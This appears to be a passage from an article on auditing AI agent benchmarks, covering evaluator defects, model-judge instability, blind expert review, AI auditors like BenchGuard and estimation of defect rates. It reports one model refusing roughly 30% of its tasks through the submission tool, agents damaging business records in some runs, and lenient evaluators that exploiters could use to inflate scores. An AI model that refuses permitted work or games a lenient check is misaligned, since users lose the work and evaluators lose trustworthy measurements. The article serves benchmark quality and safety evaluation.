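Most of the surviving defects (91) made evaluators too lenient, while 29 made them too strict. One evaluator gave full marks to a data pipeline that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". Another checked a survival analysis by searching the source code for five patterns, and passed a solution that had replaced the survival times with random numbers.

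These counts show what an evaluator can get wrong, not how often agents benefit from those errors. For example, Datacurve's own check of DeepSWE found that its tests accepted wrong work only 0.3% of the time. That rate is consistent with the counts if agents rarely leave out the exact block of code that the tests ignore.

The fourth gate mattered a lot. On Terminal-Bench, the official tests passed 44 of 133 attempts that the team had made by damaging the reference solution. People reviewed those 44 and found that only ten were false passes. The other 34 still met every requirement, often because the damage had removed only some printed output.

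A task can pass all five gates and still be defective. On SWE-bench Verified, 138 of 140 tasks passed, yet OpenAI's engineers judged at least 16% of that benchmark defective. If the 140 tasks are typical, about 23 have such defects. The gates missed these because the only correct attempt in each set was the reference solution. A test that requires a helper function called `get_annotation` passes the reference solution and fails the empty patch and the damaged one, just as a good test would. To expose the defect, someone has to write a different correct solution.

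Zhang and colleagues also set aside 33 of Terminal-Bench's 66 tasks, mostly because the reference solution failed or produced no pass-or-fail result in their environment. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a benchmark's maintainers should investigate such failures. Buchanan and colleagues traced 12 of the 28 defects they found to changes after release, such as updates to outside software. A reference solution that no longer passes may be the first sign of such a change, so maintainers should rerun reference solutions on a schedule.

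### Repeat the scoring, then the runs

The auditor should first score one stored attempt several times to see whether the evaluator is stable. Running the agent several times is more expensive and also brings in the agent's own variation. In the refund task, the auditor could score the reference solution immediately after the refund, then again two minutes later. If the result changes from fail to pass, the tool's payment queue is the likely cause.

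Model judges need this test most. The MCP-Atlas judge changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks when it was given the same input twice, even at temperature zero, a setting meant to make a model's output repeatable. It also applied its prompt's 5% tolerance for numbers unevenly, failing answers that were 4% off on 100 tasks and passing answers that were 6% off on 40.

Three repeats catch only severe instability. An evaluator that gives the wrong verdict one time in ten will give three identical verdicts 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³). With ten repeats, that falls to 35%.

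An audit that checks only a few runs can miss rare agent behaviour. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) recorded damage that agents did while working on business records. In one task, the agent passed all 32 runs but did damage in four of them. Auditing a single run would have missed the damage seven times out of eight, and auditing eight runs would still have missed it about a third of the time. On many other tasks, eight runs showed no damage, but the 95% interval for the true damage rate still reached 36.9%.

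### Have experts judge trajectories blind

Made-up attempts test only the mistakes that the auditor thought of. Real trajectories contain others, so the next step is to have at least two experts who didn't write the task judge a sample of real trajectories. For the refund task, two shop managers would see the customer's message, the policy, the agent's trajectory and the final database, but not the benchmark's verdict, the reference solution or the agent's name. Each would give a verdict and a reason before talking to the other.

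If both managers pass an attempt that the script failed, the ground truth is probably wrong. If the managers disagree, the auditor rereads the policy.

Trajectories also reveal fail verdicts that are correct but misleading. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes how researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute audited 6,390 transcripts. One model had used the submission tool to refuse roughly 30% of its tasks. Its fail verdicts on those tasks weren't evidence about what it could do.

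The audit sample has to include both passes and failures. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gives agents multi-stage data analyses, some of which they should stop partway through. Blinded experts audited 60 cases. Where the agent should have stopped, the automatic scorer marked 17% of attempts correct and the experts marked 50%. Where it should have continued, the scorer marked 90% correct and the experts 75%. The two measures aren't identical, because the scorer checked the steps the agent executed while the experts judged what its work meant. Still, an audit of failures alone would have shown only that the scorer was too strict in some cases, and would have missed that it was too lenient in others.

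Experts often judge equal numbers of passes and failures, which makes the sample unrepresentative, so the auditor has to reweight the results. Suppose an agent passed 600 of 1,000 stored attempts. Experts judge 100 of the passes and reject eight, then judge 100 of the failures and accept 15. The corrected score is

0.6 × 0.92 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 61.2%

Pooling the 200 judgments would give (92 + 15)/200 = 53.5%, which is too low because failures make up half of the sample but only 40% of the attempts. The standard error of the corrected score is about 2 points, so this audit wouldn't show that the recorded 60% was wrong overall, even though it found 23 wrong verdicts.

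The main resource an audit requires is expert time. The audit of tool-calling benchmarks took about 11 minutes per attempt. At that rate, one expert would need about 36 hours to review 200 attempts, and a second independent judgment of each attempt would double that time.

### What AI auditors can find

Because experts are slow, it helps to have a model read every task first and suggest where they should look. BenchGuard does this with one request to a model per task, in six phases. The model:

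1. works out what the instruction asks for
2. traces the reference solution line by line
3. checks whether the evaluator measures what the instruction asks
4. looks for gaps and contradictions in the instruction
5. checks file paths, software and resource limits
6. merges duplicates, so that two findings count as one if a single fix would resolve both

Each finding cites the lines at fault and has a severity and a confidence score. The confidence scores aren't calibrated, so a finding marked 0.9 isn't necessarily right nine times out of ten.

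Tu and colleagues ran BenchGuard on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific data-analysis tasks, and the benchmark's authors confirmed 12 defects. One instruction named the file `ecg_1000hz.csv`, while the reference solution read a different file. Another required molecules in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures, but the evaluator checked for drug names. Human reviewers had missed both defects in several rounds of review.

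They also audited 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. Experts had independently revised 17 of these, and the team split the revisions into 24 separate issues:

| Model | ScienceAgentBench: defects found, of 12 | BIXBench: issues found, of 24 | Findings that match an issue, on the 17 revised tasks | Findings that match an issue, on all 50 tasks | Cost for 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
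| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 7 | 11 | 83% | 31% | $0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 9 | 76% | 30% | $2.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 12 | 56% | 24% | $1.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 13 | 68% | 32% | $5.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 8 | 60% | 31% | $3.64 |
| All five | 11 | 20 | 68% | 29% | $14.38 |

The BIXBench column is the better guide to recall because experts identified its errors separately, whereas BenchGuard's own audits first found the 12 ScienceAgentBench defects. On BIXBench, the best single model found 13 of the 24 issues, and the five models together found 20, for under $15.

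The two columns of matches, which include partial ones, come closest to measuring precision. Tu and colleagues report the first and call it "finding alignment", because a finding that matches no expert revision may still be right. But that column covers only tasks known to have problems. An auditor of a new benchmark doesn't know which tasks those are and has to read every finding. Of all 383 findings, only 111 matched an issue.

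The team sorted the other 272 findings. Only 24 described a serious inconsistency, and these involved five tasks. In one task, the evaluator's clean-up step removed a minus sign. The rest were mostly generic complaints about scoring, objections to defensible scientific choices and requests for information that the agent already had. Sorting took less than an hour, so reviewers can dismiss false alarms quickly as long as each finding cites its evidence.

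*AgentSuite*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, introduces another automated auditor, called COBA. It also looks for mismatches between the request, the tools and environment, the expected answer and the scoring rules, using both a model's review and fixed rule-based checks. Fixed rules give the same result every time, and one could catch a refund task whose expected database contains an order number missing from the starting database. COBA's developers report that its results closely match those of expert reviewers on widely used agent benchmarks. This is encouraging, but the comparison can't reveal defects that both COBA and the experts miss.

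AI auditors make triage cheap, but they are often the same models as the agents under test and may share their mistakes. If a model assumes that refunds always include delivery, it will make that assumption as an agent and probably also as an auditor, and so overlook the missing policy line. The auditor could also report a correct ground truth as defective because it misread the task the same way the agent did.

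The five models tested in BenchGuard missed different issues. Only GPT-5.4 reported that model judges were tied to one way of solving a task, and only Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that one task's test data had leaked. This is a good reason to audit with models from several developers. Requiring three of the five to agree would have cut the issues found from 20 to 11, so it is better to keep every finding and let people dismiss the bad ones. There were also some issues that no model pinpointed, including an ambiguous "frequency ratio" that none came close to identifying. BenchGuard didn't test whether an auditor favours agents built on the same model.

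Full trajectories can help auditors find defects. When the auditors of ScienceAgentBench also saw the programs that agents had written, GPT-5.4 found ten defects instead of seven. On BIXBench, where only summaries of the agents' work were available, the number of issues Claude Opus 4.6 found fell from 13 to eight.

Dong and colleagues describe a model judge as "another measurement instrument that must be validated", and the same is true of an AI auditor. Zhang and colleagues tested their auditor on two evaluators. It reported nothing on the correct one and found the defect planted in the other. This is a sensible control but a very small one. BenchGuard's evidence comes mainly from scientific tasks, and its scope excludes open-ended conversational agents, so its hit rates may not carry over to the refund task.

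### Estimating how many tasks are defective

Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks. An AI auditor flags 120 of them, and experts confirm defects in 90. The experts also examine a random 60 of the 380 unflagged tasks and find defects in three, or 5%. At that rate, an estimated 0.05 × 380 = 19 unflagged tasks are defective. The estimated total is 90 + 19 = 109 defective tasks, or 21.8% of the benchmark.

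If the experts are right, the 90 is an exact count and only the 19 has sampling uncertainty. An exact 95% interval for three defects in 60 is 1.0% to 13.9%, or 4 to 53 of the unflagged tasks, which puts the total between 94 and 143, or 18.8% to 28.6%. If the experts examined 120 unflagged tasks and found six defects, the estimate would stay the same, but the interval for the total would narrow to 19.4% to 26.0%.

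An audit that skipped the unflagged sample would report 90 defective tasks, or 18%, which is below that interval. Checking the flagged tasks more carefully wouldn't fix this, because the shortfall comes from tasks that nobody opened. Even if all 60 sampled unflagged tasks had been sound, about 23 of the 380 could still be defective.

The sample also provides estimates of the auditor's recall and precision. The auditor caught 90 of an estimated 109 defective tasks, a recall of about 83%, and 90 of the 120 tasks it flagged were defective, a precision of 75%. Both figures are specific to this auditor on this benchmark, so we don't need to use a recall from other benchmarks, as we did in the rough correction of the 168-benchmark audit.

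The figure of 19 is more likely to be too low than too high, because experts have the auditor's finding to guide them when they review a flagged task but no such help with an unflagged one. Running the made-up attempts on the sampled tasks as well would reduce this difference.

### When to rescore and when to run again

After a repair, the maintainers can rescore stored attempts if two conditions hold. First, nothing that the agent could see or use has changed, including the simulated customer's script. Second, the stored record contains everything that the new evaluator reads. In the refund task, the rules work out like this:

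| Repair | What happens to old results |
|---|---|
| Correct the stored $64.00 to $46.00 | Rescore |
| Accept "$46" as well as "46.00" | Rescore, if the agents' messages are on file |
| Accept either $40 or $46 where the policy is silent | Rescore |
| Add the delivery rule to the policy | Run the agents again on every task that includes the policy |
| Make the refund tool write immediately | Run the agents again on every task that uses the tool |
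| Drop the task | Recalculate every agent's score on the remaining tasks |

The second condition is easy to overlook. If a benchmark kept only the final database, auditors can't apply a new check to the agent's messages, and if it kept only verdicts, they can't rescore anything. Storing full trajectories and final states costs far less than running every agent again.

A person should approve each repair. Tu and colleagues' BenchGuard suggests a repair with every finding, but they recommend against applying it automatically because a repair changes what the task measures. Letting a model write a new evaluator unsupervised would also be risky. On Terminal-Bench, the evaluators that Veritas generated accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, so using them would have replaced errors that were mostly lenient with strict ones.

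After a repair, the maintainers should rerun the full set of made-up attempts, because a hurried fix for "$46" might search only for "46" and pass an agent that promises $460. Sound repairs can also lower scores. After the ScienceAgentBench team repaired the tasks, one small model's success rate rose from 6.5% to 8.2%, but a fine-tuned model fell from 43.1% to 41.2% on another measure.

Version numbers can show readers which scores are comparable. Terminal-Bench's notes on version 4.0 introduced a rule that the first number goes up whenever agents must be rerun, such as after a change to a prompt, a tool or the available computing resources. Adding the delivery rule would therefore take the refund benchmark from 1.0.0 to 2.0.0. Correcting the $64.00 could raise a later digit, to show that rescored results are available. Under this rule, Terminal-Bench 2.1 would have been 3.0, because its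 repairs also required new runs.

Buchanan and colleagues recommend tying each release to digests of its tasks. A digest is a short code calculated from a task's files, and it changes if anyone edits even one character. Two teams with matching digests know that they tested the same task, regardless of the version number.

### What a benchmark should publish

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began with a common frustration. Two papers report different scores for the same model on the same benchmark, and readers can't tell whether the cause is the agent program, the settings, the choice of tasks or the evaluator's version. A benchmark that has been through an audit should publish at least:

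- the version number, with a digest for each task
- a defect log that gives, for each task, the fault, the evidence, the repair and whether agents had to run again
- original and corrected scores for the same agents, with a note on which scores come from rescoring and which from new runs
- the number of tasks before and after the audit, with a reason for each one dropped
- how many flagged and unflagged tasks people examined, and what they found in each group
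- the agent program and the time limit

The choice of agent program and the budget per task can affect scores more than benchmark repairs do. Buchanan and colleagues found that switching from one agent program to another with the same OpenAI model lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points, and that a larger budget per task closed the gap. Their repairs changed scores by at most about 12 points.

Terminal-Bench (2026) published much of this with version 2.1, including a breakdown of the 28 repaired tasks and a chart of old and new scores. By contrast, OpenAI's two 2026 audits of coding benchmarks were released without task labels. Some delay may be justified, since people can use a public list of lenient evaluators to inflate their scores. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and published their findings so that maintainers could repair the defects. Releasing the log together with the repaired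 version would avoid most of the problem.

### Which steps have evidence behind them

The execution checks have the strongest support because each confirmed defect comes with an attempt that others can run. Checking unflagged items also has good support, mainly from the expert review of ImageNet. The case for combining several AI auditors is weaker because it depends largely on 24 issues in one bioinformatics benchmark.

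The advice to read the policy before the reference solution is based on psychological research on hindsight and OpenAI's similar instruction to its engineers, not on a comparison of auditors who did and didn't follow it. The numbers of repeats (three), experts (two) and unflagged tasks (60) depend on the budget. The proposals to use version numbers and defect logs are borrowed from software development. Both make errors easier to trace, but it is not known whether they stop people from comparing incompatible scores.

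The full sequence is also a proposal. Veritas ran attempts through evaluators but did not have experts judge real trajectories blind, while BenchGuard read the tasks without running them. A fair test would plant known defects in a sound benchmark, assign separate teams either the full procedure or versions that take less work, and count the defects each team finds per hour of expert time.
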